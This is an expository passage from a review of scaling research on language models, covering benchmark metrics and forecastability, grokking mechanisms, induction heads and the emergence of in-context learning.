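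The larger model gives the right answer ten times more probability than the smaller model does, but gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer forty times more.

To see how often this matters, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each question's score and the models' compute. A correlation of 1 means that the score rises with every increase in compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation for the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 on about 90 per cent of questions. After the division, it was above 0.75 on only 40 per cent. Switching to the Brier score changed little, and grading answers as right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

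Much of the predictability is therefore lost before any all-or-nothing grading, and a softer metric cannot restore it. This qualifies the 2023 mirage paper, which had the same lead author and recommended such metrics. Testing more questions doesn't solve the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the grade changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer, so the shifts don't cancel out in the average. As compute increased, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, so it might be possible to forecast each wrong option separately. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

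A score can therefore be hard to predict even when every probability used to compute it changes smoothly, so a failed forecast is weak evidence of a regime shift. The calculation doesn't explain why the probabilities of right and wrong options begin to separate at a particular loss, as they seem to in the runs by Du and colleagues.

### Opposite trends inside a flat score

An average score can also stay flat while models improve on some questions and get worse on others, as in Zhao's example of a test that is half easy and half hard. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in 56 real models on six multiple-choice tasks. They grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by the average performance of models too small to have begun improving sharply. For MMLU, this gave ten groups of about 1,400 questions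 each.

As compute increased, performance on hard questions first got worse and then improved. Performance on easy questions improved, got worse, and then improved again. These opposite trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on easy questions began improving for the second time. From then on, both groups improved and the overall score rose quickly.

One of the hard questions asks in which direction heat doesn't flow. The small models gave the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 18 per cent, the lowest of the four options. They gave 29 per cent to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that models first get better at answering the question without the negation, which lowers their score, and only later take the negation into account. If so, the way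 models arrive at their answers would begin to change while the overall score was still flat.

Their explanation for the easy questions is weaker. They appeal to double descent, in which error rises as networks become large enough to overfit their training data and falls again in still larger ones. But Du and colleagues point out that language models usually underfit their training text. Another possible explanation is the way the questions were sorted. If small models share a bias, such as favouring the first option, then questions where the bias happens to give the right answer will count as easy. Scores on these questions will rise as the bias strengthens and fall as it fades, while scores on the hard ones will do the opposite. On one "easy" question, about how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, the small models' average probabilities fell steadily from the first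 option to the last, which could reflect either knowledge or bias.

Wu and Lo also used the pattern to make forecasts. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaged them, and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this predicted a coming rise that an ordinary S-shaped fit missed. However, they picked the cutoff for the "small" models by eye from the complete curve and chose the type of curve for each group after seeing the pattern, so both choices relied on information that a forecaster in the middle of the flat stretch would not have.

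### Forecasting scores directly from compute

The usual way to forecast a benchmark score is the two-stage method that Wei described, from compute to loss (or to the log-probability of the right answers) and from there to the score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, drop the middle step. For a score Q, rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect is 1, they fit:

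−ln Q = A / C^α

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. This is the same kind of curve as in the p^L argument. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct fit had an error of 1.5 points, while the two-stage method had an error of 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the formula for the second stage. They attribute the two-stage method's larger error to compounding, since any mistake in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score.

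These results cover only part of the curve. The fit left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are noisy. The fit can therefore show that progress is smooth once it is under way, but not how it begins. Krajewski and colleagues also report that forecasts become unreliable below an amount of compute that differs from task to task. Their models trained only on C4, a collection of web pages, stayed at chance on code and mathematics.

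Other researchers have had less success. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined models from two earlier projects and found that loss usually had no predictable relationship to task scores. Some scores rose and fell, some had no trend, and some jumped. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. The Apple team's errors were small, but it controlled the data and training recipe and used 12 popular benchmarks, so errors may be larger under other conditions or on new tasks.

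### Forecasting from models that score at chance

The harder problem is to predict a rise when every available model is still guessing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* approaches it by giving small models extra training on examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models leave chance at a higher loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves the departure point further. The method fits:

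score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B, with E = k·(ln D)^a + c

L is the pretraining loss and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The score stays at B until L falls below E, which depends on D. To predict the loss at which an ordinary model's score starts to move away from B, the forecaster reduces D to the small number of examples in a normal prompt.

The researchers fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. With all the checkpoints, it predicted the departure point to within 0.1 in loss on all four tests. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to find out how early a forecast could succeed, which gave the leads of 1.9 to 4.3 times in compute. The 0.1 tolerance is large compared with those leads, because under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 2.5 times as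 much compute. For LLaMA 2, the method predicted that success on a difficult programming benchmark would begin at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. This can't be tested within the family, because its largest model has 70 billion.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the small models as they are and make the test easier. A model might see the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger "teacher" model that has the solution helps to choose each token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help H, even for models that score almost nothing without it. More help and more compute have similar effects, so a single S-shaped curve can describe both:

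accuracy depends on β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃

The forecaster fits the curve to small models at many levels of help, then uses it to predict how a large model will perform with no help (H = 0).

The main test used Delphi, a series of models built for scaling research. Models trained with at most 10^20 operations scored about 2 per cent or less on GSM8K without help. The teacher version used these models to predict the score of a model trained with 10^23 operations, and came within 3 points of the actual 25.9 per cent. An ordinary fit to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

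This extends the forecasts from models with about four times the compute to models with a thousand times as much. OpenAI had reported a forecast across a thousandfold gap for GPT-4, but on programming problems that its smaller models could already sometimes solve. The new result still calls for caution because the large Delphi model already existed, so this was a test on held-out results rather than a forecast made in advance. Delphi was also the only one of the five families designed as a scaling series. And the forecasts needed several training runs at each model size. With only one, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

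### When the training recipe changes

Forecasts can also fail because developers find better ways to use the same compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied several thousand models after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98 per cent of models fall below. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

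On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98. This result is less precise than it sounds, because the share can't exceed 100 per cent and so can never be more than 2 points too high. Over all six benchmarks, a boundary that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The researchers tested only within the range of compute they had fitted, so the result concerns stability over time, not extrapolation to larger models.

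The boundary for hard mathematics problems kept rising, so a forecast based only on model size would have missed most of the progress in mathematics. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimate rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent.

### What a successful forecast says about mechanism

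The thousandfold forecast is evidence against one kind of regime shift, in which a mechanism appears abruptly somewhere between 10^20 and 10^23 operations and produces most of the GSM8K score, with no earlier effect on how models use help. If that had happened, the curve fitted to small models should have predicted the larger models' scores poorly. The results are consistent with a mechanism that was already forming in the small models and gradually took over, or with steady improvement of a single mechanism.

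Hints and fine-tuning can't separate these two possibilities, because each changes what it is meant to measure. In the Delphi forecast, a teacher that had the solution influenced every token, so a smooth rise in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the small model had part of the skill. Fine-tuning alters the weights, and *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* leaves open whether this speeds up a phase change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there.

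A sudden change of mechanism can also be predictable if it always happens at the same point. Anyone who has seen MMLU scores rise above chance at a loss of 2.2 can forecast when the scores of the next model trained on the same text will do the same. This requires a record of earlier transitions. Someone who had only measured the density of water between 20 and 90 °C, for example, could not extrapolate to the density of steam.

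A smooth forecast for a whole benchmark also does not rule out jumps on single questions. Krajewski and colleagues note that in OpenAI's work on GPT-4, performance on some programming problems got worse with scale before it improved, even though the average followed a predictable curve.

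## Experiments in which memorising gives way to a general rule

A forecast can be correct without showing whether a model applies a rule or recalls stored cases. This is easier to find out with small artificial tasks, because the researcher knows the rule, chooses the training cases, and can test as many checkpoints as needed. The best-studied examples involve grokking, or late generalisation, in networks that learn arithmetic on a small set of numbers.

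### Generalising long after fitting

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 0 comes after 96. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. The team trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the rest.

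The network got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all the unseen equations right. The late rise looks sudden on the usual plot, which has a logarithmic time axis, but it took up about nine-tenths of the steps in the run. The loss on unseen equations rose until about 100,000 steps and only then began to fall, so all-or-nothing grading doesn't explain the delay.

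The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network sees during training. When the task was to combine rearrangements of five objects, and training used 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would make the network take five to eight times as long to generalise. With larger shares, performance on seen and unseen cases improved almost together. Some networks only memorised their examples within the training budget, including those trained on 95 per cent of the table for one of the polynomial operations.

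### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network gets its answers. It is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network represents each number as a position on a circle. For a frequency k, it converts the number a into the sine and cosine of the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the wrapping around happens automatically, because a full turn leads back to the start. The network holds only sines and cosines, so it combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

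cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = sum over the frequencies of cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score peaks when c is the right answer.

The same method works for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn. The cosines for 5 and 4 are −0.22 and −0.90, and the sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The identities turn these into a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The candidates then score as follows:

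| Candidate c | Cosine for k = 1 | Cosine for k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Adding a second frequency widens the gap to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter much more with a modulus of 113, where a single frequency gives a gap of only about 0.0015. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

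Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening in the network. Removing the five frequencies from its output reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others cut the loss by 70 per cent. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Networks that started from other random seeds used the same method with different frequencies. Other methods are possible, though, and *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned one of two algorithms for modular addition, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza".

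### Progress that the test score hides

Once they knew the final mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They used two measures. Restricted loss keeps only the part of the output that comes from the five frequencies, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss removes only that part and tests the network on its training pairs. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for answers it had previously memorised. The two measures divide the run into three phases (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

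| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the general method grew while the test loss stayed flat, because the memorised material still interfered with the answers to unseen pairs. During cleanup, weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks the weights, removed that material and the test loss dropped. The network did undergo a regime shift, from stored answers to a rule, but the shift was mostly gradual and only its effect on the test score was sudden.

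These measures share a weakness with the softer benchmark metrics, because researchers choose both after the fact. To compute restricted loss, researchers must know which frequencies the finished network will use, and these vary with the random seed. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen.

Hidden progress explains only part of the sharpness. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network on fresh five-digit additions at every step, so problems almost never repeated and memorising them didn't help. Training and test loss then fell together, without the delay, but still in abrupt steps as the network learned each digit of the answer in turn. Limited data therefore seems to cause the delay, but not the sharpness. Nanda and colleagues speculate that each part of a circuit is nearly useless until the other parts work. Improving one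 part makes improvements to the others more useful, so learning speeds up as the circuit nears completion.

### Why the rule displaces the memorised answers

After a network has fitted its training data, it's not obvious why anything should change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, base their answer on weight decay. Training minimises

prediction loss + (α/2)·(sum of squared weights)

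where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which normally takes larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn, the network will memorise first and then gradually shift its weights towards the rule.

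Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store each additional example, while the general rule stays the same. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical training set size, and the rule more efficient above it. Varma and colleagues derived predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113.

One experiment compared networks that could only memorise, because their training answers were random, with networks that used only the rule. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but the networks that used the rule did not.

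Next, they took a network that had learned the whole table and continued training it on only a small part. If that part was below the critical size, the network lost the rule and its accuracy on the omitted pairs fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. Removing examples was enough to cause this, without adding new or conflicting ones. Accuracy changed sharply as the retained part shrank past the critical size, and the strength of weight decay barely affected where this happened. This resembles a phase transition in physics more closely than the late rise in test accuracy does, because a small change in the amount of retained data reverses which of two solutions training favours.

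The evidence is weaker for the last prediction, that near the critical size the two circuits might be equally matched and leave the network with middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way. The theory allowed this outcome but didn't require it, and the researchers suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

### Why the rule arrives late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay by how little a network's internal features change at first. A "lazy" network fits its training data while its weights stay close to their random starting values, w₀. Its output for an input x is then approximately

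f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

The term ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly each weight affects the output at the start of training. At first, these sensitivities act as fixed features, and training only adjusts how much each one counts. Random features may fit the training cases but handle new ones poorly. If training continues, the weights eventually move far enough to change the features themselves, and the network finds features that suit the task. This is called the "rich" regime.

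The account also explains why grokking needs an intermediate amount of data. Learning a quadratic function of D variables takes on the order of D² examples if the features are fixed, but only on the order of D if they can adapt. For 100 variables, that means roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100. With an amount of data between these two, a lazy network will fail on new cases while its features are nearly fixed and succeed later, once they have adapted.

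Kumar and colleagues can control the delay with a single setting, a constant that multiplies the network's output. A larger constant makes the network lazier, because its weights need to move less to produce the same change in output. When they lowered the constant in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, the delay disappeared. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) provides further support, reporting that models with fixed random features do not grok modular tasks.

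The two explanations conflict over weight decay. Kumar and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and it still grokked. Its weights also grew in overall size, whereas the efficiency explanation relies on weight decay favouring smaller weights. The million-step run by Power and colleagues had no weight decay either, but Nanda's networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, so weight decay speeds up a change that would happen anyway.

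The efficiency account explains why a network that has already learned good features should go back to memorising when examples are removed from its training data, which the lazy-to-rich account leaves open. The lazy-to-rich account offers a reason why the general circuit forms slowly, which Varma and colleagues list as an unsolved puzzle. The two accounts are probably compatible, with efficiency determining which solution the network settles on and laziness determining how long it takes to get there. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines them mathematically. In its analysis, training quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one, and weight decay can start or accelerate the drift. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as still unclear.

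The delay between memorising and generalising isn't an essential part of learning a rule, because researchers can tune it away. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced this delay, called grokking, in networks that learned from images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it even in linear regression, which has no internal features to reorganise. Late generalisation by itself is therefore poor evidence that a system has formed an abstraction.

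### A rule that reaches only some of the facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied rules that operate on stored facts, unlike modular addition, where one short rule covers every case. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, like "Anna's employer is Acme" and "Acme's home city is Oslo", and on many of the two-step conclusions that follow, such as "The home city of Anna's employer is Oslo". For 5 per cent of the facts, the network learned the fact itself but never saw a conclusion that used it.

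The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point it got at most 9 per cent of unseen conclusions right. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right if the facts involved had appeared in other conclusions. Even after 2 million steps, it had not learned to combine the facts the team had set aside.

Wang and colleagues traced this failure to where the network stores its facts. The lower layers look up Anna's employer, and the upper layers then look up the employer's city in a second copy of the facts. Training doesn't reward storing a second copy of a fact that is never used as the second step, so the upper layers lack that fact and the second lookup fails. The same design did generalise to the facts set aside when the task was to compare two entities, for example by age, because the lower layers look up both ages in parallel and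 need only one copy. A variant that shares weights between layers did better at combining the facts set aside.

In the two-step task, the network learned only a limited form of abstraction. Its procedure worked for unseen combinations of facts, but only if each fact had already appeared in other combinations during training. A test that used only those facts would not have revealed this limit.

The number of stored items explains why the procedure replaced memorisation. In one experiment there were 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts, and the training data included about 274,000 conclusions. Memorising everything means storing about 314,000 items, while the procedure needs two copies of the facts, or 80,000 items at most. Raising the number of conclusions per fact made generalisation faster, and at 18 per fact the delay nearly vanished. Adding entities at the same ratio did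 not speed it up. Wang and colleagues present this as a correction to the idea of a critical data size, but it fits the efficiency argument, because more entities enlarge both solutions while more conclusions per fact enlarge only the memorised one.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions how closely grokking is linked to the general procedure. In its experiments with transformers that share weights between layers, models that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path on familiar data as those that had. Some models grokked without using a general circuit, and others had such a circuit without grokking.

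### Telling a rule from its statistics

A network might also get unseen cases right without representing the rule, by learning the statistical patterns that the rule produces. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022, a different group from the one behind the lazy-to-rich account) describes a test for this. A player uncovers tiles on a 7 × 7 board, trying to find all the red ones while revealing as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles follow one of eight rules, such as forming a symmetrical pattern or a rectangle.

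For each rule, the researchers also made boards that resemble the originals statistically but don't come from the rule. They trained a network to predict one hidden tile from the other 48. They then started from a random board and used the network's predictions to redraw the tiles one by one, going over the whole board 20 times. The new boards closely matched the originals in the balance of colours and in how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour. The researchers call these boards "task metamers", after metamers, which are colours that look identical but consist of different mixtures of light.

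The 800 human participants did better on the boards made from rules, while the networks, which had practised on boards of the same kind, did better on the imitations. On a partly uncovered symmetrical board, for example, the main network tended to choose a tile that symmetry guaranteed to be blue, while most people chose one that had to be red. Three other network designs, including a transformer, also did better overall on the imitations.

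The pattern had exceptions. The main network did better on real rectangles and crosses than on their imitations, and people did no better on real symmetry than on imitation symmetry. The comparison is also uneven, because the people had a lifetime of experience with shapes but no training on the game, while the networks had millions of practice games and no other experience. The results show that small networks can perform well on tasks made from a rule while relying largely on something other than the rule. They are weak evidence about large language models, which learn from far more varied data.

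### From small tasks to language models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that grokking could matter for language models as developers run out of good new text, because further training on the same data might turn memorisation into understanding. Results on small tasks only partly support this. Grokking appears when a network sees a limited set of examples many times, and it disappeared when Nanda and colleagues supplied fresh examples at every step. A language model that reads most of its text only once or a few times is trained more like the network given fresh examples, although it may see some facts and phrases often enough to memorise them.

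The sharpness of the change may not carry over either. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation requires one quick memorising solution and one slow general solution, with nothing in between. Predicting ordinary text draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the circuits involved probably vary widely in how efficient they are and how quickly the network learns them. An experiment with only two solutions can't show how abrupt the change would be with thousands of partial ones.

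*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence of an abrupt change in a language model trained on ordinary text. The researchers retrained BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words, on books and Wikipedia. Some of its attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In each of three runs, these links appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones then began to rise sharply. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. However, those 10,000 steps covered more than a billion tokens, so the change was abrupt only in a relative sense.

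To test whether the links cause the grammatical ability, the researchers added a term to the training loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the loss was 2.02, compared with 1.77 in normal training, and the score on the grammar test was 67 per cent, compared with 74. Neither jump clearly appeared. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the penalty may have harmed the model in other ways, since related words are useful for more than grammar. Rewarding such attention throughout training left the grammar score at 74 per cent and raised the loss to 2.39.

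The timing of the penalty also mattered. When the researchers applied it only for the first 3,000 steps, the model was slightly better at 100,000 steps than with normal training, although the advantage faded in longer runs. Chen and colleagues think the early penalty gave a competing strategy time to develop. When they removed the penalty much later, the grammatical links never appeared suddenly. Even the model they penalised throughout scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing on the grammar test, so it must have judged many of the sentences some other way.

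## How in-context learning appears during training

In the grokking experiments, a network learned one rule for one task. In-context learning requires a more general procedure for working out new tasks from examples in the prompt. Researchers have watched this procedure form in language models and in small networks trained on artificial tasks. In the small networks, they can also make it appear, stall or fade by changing the training data.

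### Learning inside learning

Meta-learning has an outer loop and an inner loop. In the outer loop, training adjusts the network's weights over many tasks. In the inner loop, the weights stay fixed, and the network gets better at one task as it sees more examples of it. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, give the example of a biologist who has measured three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next one. Suppose that the mean lengths of species vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The best prediction weights each piece of information by one over its variance:

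(10/9 + 16/4 + 12/4 + 15/4) / (1/9 + 3/4) ≈ 13.8 cm

This is Bayesian inference, and its answer is a little below the average of the three measurements (14.3 cm) because most species are smaller.

A network can learn to make such predictions without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. In the outer loop, it sees measurements from many species, and training raises the probability it gives to each next measurement. No method gives the next measurement a higher average log-probability across all the species than Bayesian inference, so training pushes the network towards it. Binz and colleagues note that the network must also be large enough to represent the Bayesian answer, and that training must find it. They know of no theorem guaranteeing that training will.

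For a language model, pretraining is the outer loop and reading the prompt is the inner loop. Early meta-learning researchers designed training tasks that forced networks to learn from the input sequence, for example by reshuffling the labels of images in every sequence. Developers of language models didn't do this in pretraining, but in-context learning appeared as a by-product of predicting text.

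### How an induction head copies a pattern

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, trace much of in-context learning to a pair of attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains the name Marchetti, which the tokeniser splits into "March" and "etti". At "etti", the first head attends to the previous token and marks the position as "preceded by March". When "March" appears again later, the second head, called the induction head, attends to the position with that mark and copies "etti" from it, which makes "etti" more probable as the next token.

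The second head relies on marks that the first has already made, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to do this. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by running the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of real language doesn't help.

### A jump early in training

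Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run each. They measured in-context learning as how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this score rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near the start. The final score was similar in models of very different sizes.

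All-or-nothing grading can't explain the rise, because the score is a difference between two losses. Other choices of position gave the same result. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a small bump there, where it fell more steeply than before or after. A new skill usually affects too few tokens to show up in the average loss (Olsson and colleagues give arithmetic as an example), so a change that is visible there must affect a large share of the model's predictions.

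Some predictions got worse during the jump. The researchers tested models on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". The models got better at completing the name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter", because they now repeated the earlier pattern and gave "Dursley" a higher probability after "Mrs". Strengthening the existing mechanism would be unlikely to produce both changes, so they are good evidence of a regime shift.

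The shift is abrupt only relative to the length of a whole training run. It happened within a window of 2.5 billion tokens, although for the large models it was over within the first 1 or 2 per cent of training. Each large model also had only about 15 checkpoints, too few to show the shape of the rise.

### Which evidence is causal

Olsson and colleagues rate their own evidence by type of model. (Besides attention heads, most transformers have layers of neurons that process each position separately.)

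| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with neuron layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The strongest evidence comes from removing heads from small trained models. In the attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In another experiment, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could match on a blend of a token and the one before it, which does the first head's job. With this change, one-layer models made the jump for the first time, and deeper models made it earlier. This links the jump to the ability to form induction heads, but the change may also help the models in other ways.

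The researchers did not remove heads from their large models, so the evidence for those models is mostly about timing. They also found heads in a model with 13 billion parameters that pass the random-sequence test and do more than literal copying. One matches words across English, French and German. Another was tested on a list in which each line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number that depends on the type of pair. When predicting the number, this head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, compared with about a quarter if its attention had been spread evenly. The copying mechanism can therefore support looser kinds of matching, but a few examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

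Alternatively, models may learn during the same window to combine the work of different layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at once. Induction heads would then be one result of the change and might not cause most of the improvement. The steady score afterwards doesn't settle the question either, because the loss at the 50th token keeps falling, and models may need new mechanisms to keep the same lead over this better baseline.

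### From stored tasks to a general method

Induction heads explain how a model can reuse what is in its prompt, but not whether it can learn a task unlike any it has trained on. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this with linear regression. Each task is a list of eight hidden coefficients, w. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers, x, and a target, y. The target is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus noise. The transformer predicts each target from its inputs and the examples before it. The researchers varied the number of training tasks, M, up to about a million, and tested the transformer on new tasks.

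The best method for the training tasks is a weighted average of their coefficients:

w_stored = sum over the M tasks of p_i·w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−E_i / 2σ²)

E_i is the total squared error that task i's coefficients would make on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A stored task that fits the prompt well gets nearly all the weight. The best method for all possible tasks is ridge regression, which doesn't refer to the training tasks:

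w_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs seen so far, one example per row, y holds their targets, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits the examples while keeping the coefficients small. A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose tasks have only one coefficient, the network has stored tasks with coefficients −1 and 1, and σ² is 0.25. The prompt shows two examples, with inputs 1 and 2 and targets that happen to contain no noise:

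| True coefficient | Average of stored tasks | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a stored task) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 (a new task) | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks performed like the stored-task average, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. The effect of adding more data from the same tasks changed at a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Below the threshold, more data made the transformer more like the stored-task average, while above it, more data made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though it was trained only on the original set of tasks.

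For any fixed amount of training, the change from one method to the other was gradual as M increased. With more data, the transformers on either side of the threshold differed more, so the change became steeper. Raventós and colleagues infer that it would become a sharp phase transition with unlimited data per task. Zhao recommends this kind of test, and here the amount of data takes the place of the system's size. But the sharp limit is extrapolated from a few doublings of the data.

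The transformers above the threshold had learned the optimal method for the wider population of tasks. They were not minimising their training loss, because the stored-task average would still have scored slightly better on the training tasks. On new tasks, the transformer also beat an average that blurred each stored task by the best possible amount, so blurred memory doesn't explain the result. The researchers suspect that something in the training process favours the general method, just as adding weight decay does by lowering the threshold.

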